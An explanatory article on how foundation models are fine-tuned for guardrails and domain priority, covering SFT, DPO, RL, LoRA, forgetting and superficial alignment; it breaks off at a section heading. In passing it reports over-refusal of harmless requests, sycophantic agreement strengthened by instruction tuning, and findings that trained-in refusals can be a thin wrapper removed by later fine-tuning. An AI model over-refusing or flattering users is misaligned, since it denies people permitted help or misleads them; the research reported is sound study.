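# Fine-tuning foundation models on domain data to add guardrails and prioritise information

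## How a general model is trained and then fine-tuned

Fine-tuning is the further training of a machine-learning model that has already had long general training. The starting point is usually a foundation model, a term Stanford researchers coined in 2021 for a model trained on very broad data so that others can adapt it to many uses. Large language models, which write text, are the most familiar kind. Stanford HAI's *What is Fine-Tuning?*, a glossary entry from the university's institute for human-centred AI, gives medical terminology and legal documents as typical material for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning takes far less data and computing power than training a model from scratch.

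Organisations fine-tune models to keep them within limits the organisation has set, known as guardrails, and to make them prioritise information from its own field. They often do both. A legal publisher, for example, may need a model that declines to help forge a court document and relies on the statute in force rather than an old blog post about it. Fine-tuning for either purpose changes the numbers inside the model, so we first explain what those numbers do.

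### Tokens, weights and the next-token loss

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token is a common word, a piece of a rarer word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, often around a hundred thousand. Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The software then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The scores depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that the model multiplies its input by. Before training, the weights are random and the model produces gibberish.

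Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, replaces the random weights with useful ones by having the model predict text that already exists. For a document of $N$ tokens, the quantity that training tries to make small is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_k \mid x_{<k})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $x_k$ for the token at position $k$, and $x_{<k}$ for everything before it. The term $p_\theta(x_k \mid x_{<k})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The whole expression is the next-token loss, also called cross-entropy. A token that the model predicted with certainty adds nothing to the loss, one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The training software works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then shifts the weight a little in the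 direction that lowers it. A setting called the learning rate controls how far. The correct answer is always the next token in the text, so nobody has to label the data and the dataset can be enormous. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

The result is a base model, which may not respond as a chatbot would. Given the question "What is the time limit for a breach of contract claim?", it may answer, but it may also add four more exam questions or a forum post from somebody with a contract dispute, because all of these follow such a question somewhere in the training text. *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes base models as having broad statistical knowledge but no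 reliable ability to follow instructions or hold a safe and truthful conversation. Further training turns a base model into an instruction-tuned model, which answers requests and usually refuses some of them.

A company can fine-tune either a base model or an instruction-tuned one, and the one it picks is called the starting model. An instruction-tuned model has already learned how to respond and when to refuse, which saves work, but later training can damage that behaviour. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose model that Thomson Reuters built from an open Qwen model, with an emphasis on legal, tax and journalistic work. The report considers an instruction-tuned start vital, but warns that the usual recipes for adapting base models don't straightforwardly apply to instruction-tuned ones.

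### One training step, with numbers

Suppose a user asks a model how to forge a court seal and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the reply can begin with only one of three tokens. "Sure" begins a reply that complies, "Sorry" begins a refusal, and "Well" could begin either. The developers add a training example in which the right reply starts with "Sorry".

| First token of the reply | Before | After one step | After two steps |
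|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| "Well" | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| "Sorry" | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

With the cross-entropy loss, the slope for each score is the token's probability, minus one if the token is the target. At a learning rate of 1, the step lowers the score of "Sure" by 0.70 and that of "Well" by 0.20, and raises the score of "Sorry" by 0.90. Softmax then gives the second column of probabilities, and the loss on this token falls from 2.30 to 1.12. The probability of "Well" rises slightly even though its score fell, because the score of "Sure" fell much further. The same calculation describes a model learning a lawyer's phrase if "The judge dismissed the claim with" replaces the question and "prejudice" replaces "Sorry".

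Two things in this example are unrealistic. A learning rate of 1 is huge. And a real step moves weights rather than scores, and the same weights serve every other prompt as well. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* is a study of this spillover. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) approximates the effect that training on prompt $x$ with answer $y$ has on a different prompt $x'$ as

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta \; \mathcal{A}(x')\, \mathcal{K}(x', x)\, \mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

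where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mathcal{G}$ holds the slopes just computed (0.70, 0.20 and −0.90 in the example). $\mathcal{K}$ measures how far the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. If $\mathcal{K}$ is large for "how do I forge a court seal" and "what does a court seal look like", then a lesson in refusing the one is partly a lesson in refusing the other. Refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones is called over-refusal, and anyone who trains a guardrail has to watch for it.

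### Continued pretraining

The simplest way to fine-tune a model is to continue pretraining it with the same loss on different text, such as case law, clinical guidelines or company filings. The documents have no questions or answers marked in them. Developers use continued pretraining to give a model the vocabulary and facts of a field. When they curate the documents heavily and mix them with general material, the stage is often called mid-training. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, weighted towards mathematics, code and factual questions. Ettinger and colleagues included some instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later stages.

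A model that has learned a textbook's contents in this way may still answer questions about them poorly, because its training loss measures how well it continues the text.

### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) each item of data is a request $x$ paired with the answer $y$ that the developers want. The loss is the same cross-entropy, except that it counts only the $L$ tokens of the answer:

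$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{k=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

The model reads the request $x$ but is not trained to predict it. Most base models learn to answer requests through SFT, which is also a direct way to teach a format, a tone or a refusal. Chen and colleagues, circuit researchers at Fudan University, used 20 textbooks for both continued pretraining and SFT. The raw text used for continued pretraining came to 7.26 million tokens. Rewritten as questions with reasoning, solutions and answers, it grew to 112.65 million tokens for SFT.

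Olmo 3's smaller reasoning model was trained on about 2.27 million supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples, dominated by mathematics and code. Guardrail training made up only 4 per cent of them, or about 90,000 examples from safety datasets.

SFT can only teach a model to imitate. It treats every token of the target answer as correct, and the data don't show which other answers would be worse. Ettinger and colleagues ran into this limit when they trained their model on still more answers from a stronger model, Qwen3 32B, and their model's performance dropped. The answers became useful again when the team paired each one with a poorer answer from a tiny model and trained on the contrast between the two.

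### Direct preference optimisation

The method they used for this was direct preference optimisation (DPO). Its data are triples: a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. People may have judged the pair, another model may have, or the developers may have arranged the contrast on purpose. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the standard loss:

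$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred answer (the winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser). The term $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to a whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. The term $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability under a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before the stage began. The ratio $\rho(y)$ therefore measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since then. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A larger value of the positive constant $\beta$ keeps the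 trained model closer to the reference model.

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is 0.693. With $\beta$ at 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss on that pair to 0.626. The slope is steepest for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order, so these pairs get more weight in training. Rafailov and colleagues found that a cruder version without this weighting could cause a model to degenerate.

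However, the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. If the preferred answer became half as likely and the rejected one fell to an eighth of its earlier probability, the loss would again be 0.626, even though the model would have become worse at producing the answer its developers wanted. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyses a related side effect of pushing an answer down. In the three-token example above, one step away from "Sorry" lowers its probability from 0.10 to 0.02, but also lowers that of "Well" from 0.20 to 0.14. Nearly all the freed probability goes to "Sure", which was already the most likely token. To help keep the preferred answer likely, Chen and colleagues at Thomson Reuters added an SFT term to the DPO loss, which favours a high probability for that answer regardless of the rejected one.

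DPO suits qualities that are easier to compare than to write down, such as whether a refusal is firm without being preachy, or whether an answer cites the better of two authorities.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) does without target answers. The data are prompts plus some means of scoring, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In its classic form the goal is

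$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, averaged over prompts and over the model's own answers. The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from this same objective, as a way to reach its optimum without a separate reward model or fresh answers at every step.

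The reward can come from several sources. In RL from human feedback, annotators rank several answers to a prompt, and a second model learns to predict their rankings (*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, 2026). When a program can check the answer, as with arithmetic or code, the program supplies the reward directly. For open-ended work, another language model often scores the answer against a list of criteria.

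*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a training run with automatic checks. The run had only 20 steps, and at each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 256 prompts, 4,096 in all. The training compared each answer's reward with the average reward of the other 15 answers to the same prompt. If four of the 16 succeed and a success earns 1, each success is 0.80 above its comparison average and each failure is 0.27 below. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, so it makes sense that the researchers kept only prompts on which the model succeeded some of the time. They also dropped the KL term, which shows that RL does not require it.

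*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) models a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) run as a series of model versions whose cross-entropy to the target data never rises, and a reinforcement learning (RL) run as a series whose expected reward never falls. In these definitions, the SFT target includes the model's intermediate text, while the RL target covers only the prompt and the final answer. Anything the reward leaves out can drift. For example, a developer who rewards a model for the number of citations in a legal memo will get many citations, but has to score their accuracy separately.

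### LoRA

The methods so far differ in their data and their loss. A separate decision is which weights to let move. Full fine-tuning lets all of them move, which is what Thomson Reuters did in Thomson's main training runs. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper option, low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small addition to them:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

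$W_0$ is one of the model's weight matrices, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The developer chooses a small number for $r$, the rank. The constant $\alpha$ scales the addition. $B$ starts at zero, so on the first step the model behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning.

A matrix of 4096 by 4096 has 16,777,216 weights, while at rank 16, $B$ and $A$ together have 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 numbers to train, less than 1 per cent as many. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a still lower rank of 8. After training, the developer can add $BA$ to $W_0$ and run the model at its normal speed, or keep the additions as separate files and swap them by task. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues reduced each file to 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for a full copy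 of the model.

The drawback is that the change to each matrix can have at most $r$ independent directions. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that adapting a model to a task needs only a few. Experiments are needed to determine whether a few are also enough for a large body of new facts.

### Guardrails in the weights and outside them

A guardrail is a limit on a model's behaviour, such as a topic it will not help with, a claim it will not make without a source, or a tone it must keep. Guardrails added by training are stored in the model's weights, as are the refusal in the worked example and whatever Olmo 3 learned from its 90,000 safety examples. Anyone who downloads the weights therefore gets the guardrails too. Training makes the intended behaviour more likely but cannot guarantee it. In the worked example, the probability of "Sorry" was 0.58 after two steps, and no amount of training would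 raise it to exactly 1.

An external guardrail is a separate filter, often a smaller model, that checks requests before they reach the main model or answers before they reach the user. Its operator can update it in an afternoon without changing the main model, but it offers no protection when someone runs the model's weights without the filter. It can be impossible for outsiders to tell whether a guardrail is an external filter or built into the model. Chen and colleagues at Thomson Reuters left closed commercial models out of one adversarial safety test because undisclosed filters may have been screening the requests or answers.

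A written instruction placed ahead of every conversation, such as "do not give medical advice", is outside the model's weights, but it works only to the extent that training has made the model follow such instructions. It therefore fits neither description neatly.

### Two senses of prioritising information

"Prioritising" legal or medical information can mean that a model stores a lot of it in its weights. Continued pretraining on statutes makes the model more likely to reproduce their wording and content, even when its prompt contains no documents. Prioritising can also mean that the model prefers some sources to others when it answers, such as a licensed database over the open web, a supplied document over what it learned in training, or the ruling in force over the one it replaced. DPO or RL can train this preference without adding facts to the model.

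A model can have either without the other. In law the preference is especially hard to train, because the right source depends on the question. As Chen and colleagues at Thomson Reuters point out, an old precedent may still bind while a newer one has lost its force, and a valid document can be wrong for the date or jurisdiction the user has in mind.

Neither kind of priority strictly requires fine-tuning. Prompting means putting instructions or material into the text that the model reads. Retrieval automates part of this by using software to look up documents relevant to a question and supply them with it. Both methods leave the weights unchanged, so their effect ends with the conversation, and an editor can correct a retrieved document as soon as the law changes. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it affects every later answer, but a fact learned that way does not update after training.

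*NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal questions, compares these routes. When answering from memory, open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) guessed at the law on most questions. One of them, GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, scored 2.91 from memory and gained 2.52 points with a search tool. Four others, including OpenThai 2.0 Legal, never used the tool. When the prompt included the sections of law that the court had cited, the best open-weight model scored 6.38, and its remaining weakness was in reasoning from statute to case. Retrieval can therefore supply the text, but a model must have learned to search for it and reason from it, skills that fine-tuning may or may not teach.

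### Training from scratch, and what fine-tuning can destroy

A developer who trains a model from scratch starts from random weights, pays for pretraining and controls all the training data. Ettinger and colleagues calculated that training the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors, which would cost 2.75 million US dollars at rental prices. Pretraining and the extra stages of base training took roughly 47 of those days, and SFT, DPO and RL took nine. The cost estimate covers only training with a recipe the team had already worked out, so a newcomer would spend more.

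Starting from an existing model avoids most of that cost but risks forgetting, which is the loss of earlier abilities or behaviour through later training. Fine-tuning a model on contracts changes weights that its arithmetic, its French and its refusals also depend on, and a loss computed only on contracts doesn't measure whether these get worse. Researchers described this problem in neural networks in the late 1980s and called it catastrophic forgetting. According to Chen and colleagues at Thomson Reuters, forgetting in today's large models is more often a gradual loss of particular skills, which makes it harder to notice.

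In replay, the oldest remedy for forgetting, the developer mixes earlier or general data into the new training data so that the loss still reflects the model's old skills. For example, when the Olmo team trained their models on very long documents, they kept short texts from the previous stage in the mixture.

Model merging works after the fact. It averages the weights from before and after a stage of training,

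$$\theta_{\mathrm{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\mathrm{before}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\mathrm{after}}$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. A weight that stood at 0.20 before and 0.60 after becomes 0.30 when $\lambda$ is 0.25. The developer tries several values of $\lambda$ and tests each merged model on both the old skills and the new, since the averaging pulls back the changes that taught the domain along with those that did the damage.

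## What changes inside a model when it is fine-tuned

When a fine-tuned model does something its starting model did not, the training may have given it a new ability or led it to use one it already had. The difference matters for guardrails because a model that has only stopped using an ability can start using it again.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *LIMA* that fine-tuning mostly redirects what a model has already learned. Their superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a few examples should be enough. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-weight base model on 1,000 examples, without any preference training or RL, and asked people to compare its answers to 300 prompts with those of other models.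 The judges found its answer as good as GPT-4's or better in 43 per cent of cases. It also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 fine-tuning examples taught it to refuse. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to just six of the ten malicious ones.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had an instruction-tuned Llama 2 model write an answer, then checked how its base model ranked each token. The tuned model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7 per cent of the time and among its top three 92.2 per cent of the time. Across three pairs of tuned and base models, only 5 to 7 per cent of tokens fell outside the top three. Many of these were words like "However" and "Thank", or words that begin a refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Words that carried facts rarely fell outside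 the top three.

However, this test gives the base model the tuned model's text up to each position, including an opening the base model might never have written. It also counts every token equally, even though replacing "Sure" with "Sorry" in the court seal example changes one token and reverses the whole reply.

Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team measured how much such tokens matter in *Sparse but Critical* (2026). The team compared a 32-billion-weight base model with two versions trained by RL on mathematics. Over 83 per cent of token positions had barely changed in one version, and over 98 per cent in the other. Replacing a small fraction of the base model's tokens with the RL model's choices as it wrote recovered the RL model's gains. Putting a few base-model tokens into the RL model's answers erased those gains. SFT on the same base model changed far more positions.

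Other researchers found that some abilities require more than a change of format. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), Raghavendra and colleagues trained one model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and others on 1,000 examples of a particular task, such as school mathematics. The task-specific models did much better at their tasks. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes a stricter test, in which researchers adjusted only the final step that turns a model's internal state into token scores. This reproduced the safety gains of full training but not all of the gains in mathematics and truthfulness, so learning to refuse seems to require a shallower change than learning mathematics.

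### Counting the bits

Part of the trouble was that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced both words with a length:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $T$ is a task, $\delta$ is the score to reach and $P_\theta$ is a computer program that can use the model's weights $\theta$. The program might contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a set of LoRA weights. $C$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the score. The hypothesis is that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute this minimum length, but the length of any program that reaches the score gives an upper bound on it.

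The limits were low. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the base models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about as long as a paragraph of plain text, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2 per cent.

The researchers also compared stages of training. With random weights, the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 never scored above 1.1 per cent on the same test with any program. After pretraining it could reach 67.6 per cent, but only with a program of about 5 million bits. After instruction training and the stages that follow it, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference to the score. On this evidence, pretraining makes a good score possible, and later training greatly shortens the program needed to reach it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that Olmo 3's later training included GSM8K training data, which could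 explain part of the effect.

This supports the hypothesis well for skills such as mathematics, translation and following instructions, but not for new facts, such as the contents of a statute passed after pretraining. The program would have to contain the statute's text or something equivalent, so its length would grow with the number of new facts.

### Where in the network the change sits

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes an internal state, a long list of numbers, for every token. Components called attention heads let the state at one token draw on the states of earlier tokens. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict a property from these states. If the probe succeeds, the states contain information about that property, whether or not the model's answers reflect it.

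*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with answers in six base models and their fine-tuned versions. In one task, the models judged whether statements were true, including statements containing "not". Probes detected the truth almost perfectly in every model, but the answers of several base models did not reflect it. Fine-tuning corrected those answers. In the other task, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes did well here too, but fine-tuning made the answers worse on average.

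In both tasks, fine-tuning mainly changed how the model turned information it already had into an answer, but the change extended beyond the last layers. For two models whose developers had published a version from each stage, Laubrock combined the lower layers of one version with the upper layers of another. These tests traced the drop in the authorship task to SFT and to weights in the early layers. The pattern differs between models. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) recommends testing both arrangements and describes a mathematics model, OpenMath2, whose late layers kept much of their effect even when their input came from the base model's early layers.

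Fine-tuning can also strengthen unwanted behaviour. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines why a model agrees with a user's wrong answer. The attention heads responsible already had this effect in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but the effect of the ten strongest early heads was more than twice as large in the instruction-tuned version.

### Old abilities under a thin change

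A large model's abilities before fine-tuning are hard to determine, so Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built small models with known abilities for *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. In the main experiment, they pretrained a model to count occurrences of a given letter in a string, mostly "a", and then fine-tuned it to count "b". In some of the fine-tuning data, each string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one.

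Models that had seen few examples of counting "b" in pretraining took this shortcut and got worse at counting "a". But when the researchers deleted just 5 to 15 neurons, the models could count "a" again and got worse at counting "b". Linear probes could also usually still recover the number of "a"s from the models' internal states. Jain and colleagues call the thin change that fine-tuning added a "wrapper".

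They then tried something closer to ordinary language, using models that wrote short children's stories. They fine-tuned the pretrained models to stop writing plot twists. One model then wrote twists in 12 per cent of its stories, the same rate as a comparison model that had never seen twists in pretraining. The researchers next trained both to write twists. After 30 steps, the first model included them in 56 per cent of its stories and the comparison model in 31 per cent. After 300 steps, the figures were 69 and 44 per cent.

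A refusal or a poor answer therefore doesn't prove that a model has lost an ability. A better test is how quickly the ability returns under further training. A trained-in guardrail may be a wrapper of this kind, and Jain and colleagues warn that someone could remove it by accident while fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose. A skill that seems lost after domain training may also need only a little further training to recover.

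The experiments used small models and artificial tasks, and fine-tuning didn't always just add a wrapper. With a higher learning rate and no shortcut in the data, it changed the underlying computation in some models.

### What continued pretraining does to the weights

Those experiments used fairly light fine-tuning. Continued pretraining runs over billions of tokens, so it might be expected to rebuild more of the model. Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026), in *Diffract*, studied it in OLMo 2 models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights, on mathematics, instructions, code and general text. They split each weight matrix into three parts:

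$$W = U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

This is the singular value decomposition. The columns of $V$ are directions in the matrix's input, the columns of $U$ are directions in its output, and $\Sigma$ holds the singular values. For each direction in $V$, the matrix multiplies the input's component along that direction by the matching singular value and outputs the result along the matching direction in $U$.

Continued pretraining changed the directions of the singular vectors but hardly changed the singular values. Putting the original singular values back into the trained model did not affect its quality.

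Some attention heads changed a lot in every domain, others only for mathematics or only for instructions. Borodin and colleagues ranked the heads by how much more they had changed in domain training than in training on general text, then reset heads to their earlier weights, starting with the least domain-specific. They could reset up to 60 per cent of the heads without a significant loss of quality, though the network outside the attention heads kept its updates. Resetting about 15 per cent of the heads raised the 7-billion-weight model's mathematics accuracy by up to 4 per cent.

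A second test dropped the smallest singular values from the update, which is the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning. The 13-billion-weight model's update could lose 70 per cent of its singular values, and the 7-billion-weight model's could lose half, with no measurable drop in mathematics accuracy. The smallest model tolerated less removal. Keeping half of the directions in a matrix with 4,096 of them still leaves 2,048, compared with 16 in a LoRA of rank 16. These updates were therefore far from low-rank, although a LoRA trained from the start might find a more compact solution.

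Averaging the weights of models trained on two different domains also gave smooth intermediate results, and the results were better in larger models. Model merging, which Thomson's developers also used, depends on this property. Training one model on a mixture of data from both domains still worked better than averaging. All of these results come from one family of models with one training recipe.

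### A formula for forgetting

None of this tells a developer how much a given training run will damage. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, tried to predict it. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, and fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, including court opinions and medical papers. They varied the amount of domain text and mixed in between 0 and 5 per cent of pretraining data, which made 1,500 runs in all. Their measure of forgetting was the rise in next-token loss on the original pretraining text, and this formula fitted it well:

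$$\Delta = E + \frac{A\,D^{\beta}}{\left[N\,(1+Bp)\right]^{\alpha}}$$

$\Delta$ is the rise in loss, $D$ is the number of distinct tokens of domain text, $N$ is the number of weights in the model, and $p$ is the share of pretraining data in the mixture. The researchers fitted the other constants separately for each domain. More domain text means more forgetting, and a larger model or a larger $p$ means less. The average error was about 0.5 per cent.

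For court opinions, $\alpha$ is 0.78, $\beta$ is 0.36, $A$ is 596, $B$ is 263 and $E$ is 0.06. With 30 million tokens of domain text, the published constants give these rises in loss:

| Domain text | Weights in model | No pretraining data | 1 per cent pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 41 million | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Court opinions | 1.27 billion | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Medical papers | 41 million | 0.38 | 0.16 |
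| Medical papers | 1.27 billion | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Mathematics exercises | 41 million | 1.82 | 0.12 |
| Mathematics exercises | 1.27 billion | 0.20 | 0.06 |

Training on mathematics exercises does the most damage, and replay helps most with it, because the exercises look least like ordinary web text. Most of the damage that remains in the larger model is the constant $E$. Bethune and colleagues attribute $E$ to the learning rate, which was higher than at the end of pretraining and undid some of pretraining's last improvements.

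They recommend mixing in 1 per cent pretraining data as a rule of thumb. In one run this came to about 600,000 tokens and barely reduced performance on the domain text. A developer who starts from somebody else's model may not have its pretraining data and would need a substitute. The loss on web text is also a poor measure of refusals, which make up a tiny part of such text, so a model could lose a guardrail while this loss stays almost level.

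### LoRA against full fine-tuning

LoRA leaves the original weights fixed, so we might expect it to forget less than full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues tested this in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) by training models on code and mathematics and scoring how well they kept their earlier abilities. After continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of code, the score was 0.617 with LoRA at rank 256 and 0.545 with full fine-tuning. For mathematics, the scores were almost the same, at 0.616 with LoRA and 0.613 with full fine-tuning. LoRA forgot less at lower ranks. It also learned less than full fine-tuning, so it may have forgotten less only because it had changed the model less.

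*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning when the models had learned their new task equally well. At high learning rates, however, LoRA caused more. Ordinary LoRA also does not fully prevent forgetting. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), it substantially reduced performance on the source domain, and adding a penalty on the LoRA weights made the drop about 4 percentage points smaller.

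In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab varied LoRA's rank from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate at each setting. On small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning and used about two-thirds of the computation per step. To do so, it had to be applied to all the layers, rather than only the attention matrices as Hu and colleagues had originally recommended, and it needed a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. LoRA learned less efficiently when the dataset was too large for its capacity, which fits the earlier findings on continued pretraining.

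In RL, even a rank-1 LoRA was enough. Thinking Machines Lab's explanation is that RL supplies little information to store. Each answer earns one reward, which carries about one bit, so 10,000 problems with 32 answers each supply about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 LoRA for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million weights, enough to hold that information. SFT, by contrast, supplies information with every token.

The company measured learning but not forgetting. LoRA needs a higher learning rate to learn well, and it can cause more forgetting than full fine-tuning when the rate is too high, so a developer who follows the company's advice should still test the skills the model had before fine-tuning.

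### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The choice of training method may matter more than the choice of weights. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-weight instruction-tuned Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, running both SFT and RL with dozens of settings. Among models that did equally well on the new task, those trained with RL had lost almost none of their performance on six general tests, while those trained with SFT had lost much more.

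The KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task, predicted how much the model forgot. It accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition model, where the researchers could run many versions of the experiment, and 71 per cent in the language models. The size of the change in the weights predicted forgetting much less well, so the share of updates that Diffract could discard is not a measure of how much a model has forgotten.

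RL keeps this divergence small because it trains on the model's own answers. Suppose a model can word the correct answer to a question in two ways, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and gives a wrong answer with probability 0.2. RL can remove the wrong answer and scale up the other two, to 0.625 and 0.375. The KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old is 0.22. If an SFT dataset always uses the second wording, the probability of that wording moves towards 1 and the divergence approaches 1.20, even though both methods lead to a model that always answers correctly.

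RL also penalises wrong answers, which ordinary SFT does not, and this might have explained why RL causes less forgetting. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model only on its own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones. It kept its old skills about as well as a model trained with full RL. A method that penalised wrong answers but took all its examples from outside the model caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

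SFT therefore does not necessarily cause more forgetting than RL. When the researchers used SFT to train the image model on the correct labels closest to its existing predictions, it forgot even less than with RL. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) also found much smaller shifts after RL than after SFT, in a 14-billion-weight model. Whether the relationship holds in the largest models is unknown, and none of the six general tests measured refusals.

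### Predicting a domain fine-tune

Suppose a legal publisher wants to train Llama 3.1 8B on a billion tokens of case law. Thinking Machines Lab cites estimates that each token holds about one bit of information and each weight can store two bits. Memorising the whole corpus would then take about 500 million trainable weights. A rank-256 LoRA on all layers has 700 million, which should be enough. A rank-16 LoRA has about 44 million, enough for roughly 88 million tokens. This calculation overstates the need, because the publisher wants the model to learn the law, not recite every judgment. It still suggests that rank 16 is a poor choice for the corpus but a reasonable one for a few thousand example refusals.

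The publisher can also forecast forgetting from small trials. Bethune and colleagues fitted their formula to models of up to 334 million weights and 3 million tokens of domain text, then predicted the loss on pretraining text for larger models and datasets with an average error of 0.83 per cent. The largest trial took under 30 minutes on four processors, while the largest run it helped to predict took up to seven hours on eight. However, an 8-billion-weight model is much larger than any they tested. During the real run, the publisher could track the KL divergence on its own legal prompts, which requires no data from the old tasks.

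It is harder to predict how fine-tuning on one kind of text will affect a model's performance on related kinds. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news writing to a model's fine-tuning data. The model became better at telling the two apart in newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages it tended to judge the human ones more AI-like than the AI ones. A publisher that tested the model only on news would have missed this problem.

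## Adding new facts: controlled experiments and medical models

A legal publisher might fine-tune a model on judgments issued after its pretraining so that it could answer questions about them from memory. This can work, but the training data usually have to express each fact in many different ways. With too little variety, the model learns few of the new facts and may get worse at recalling old ones.

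### Sorting facts by whether the model knows them

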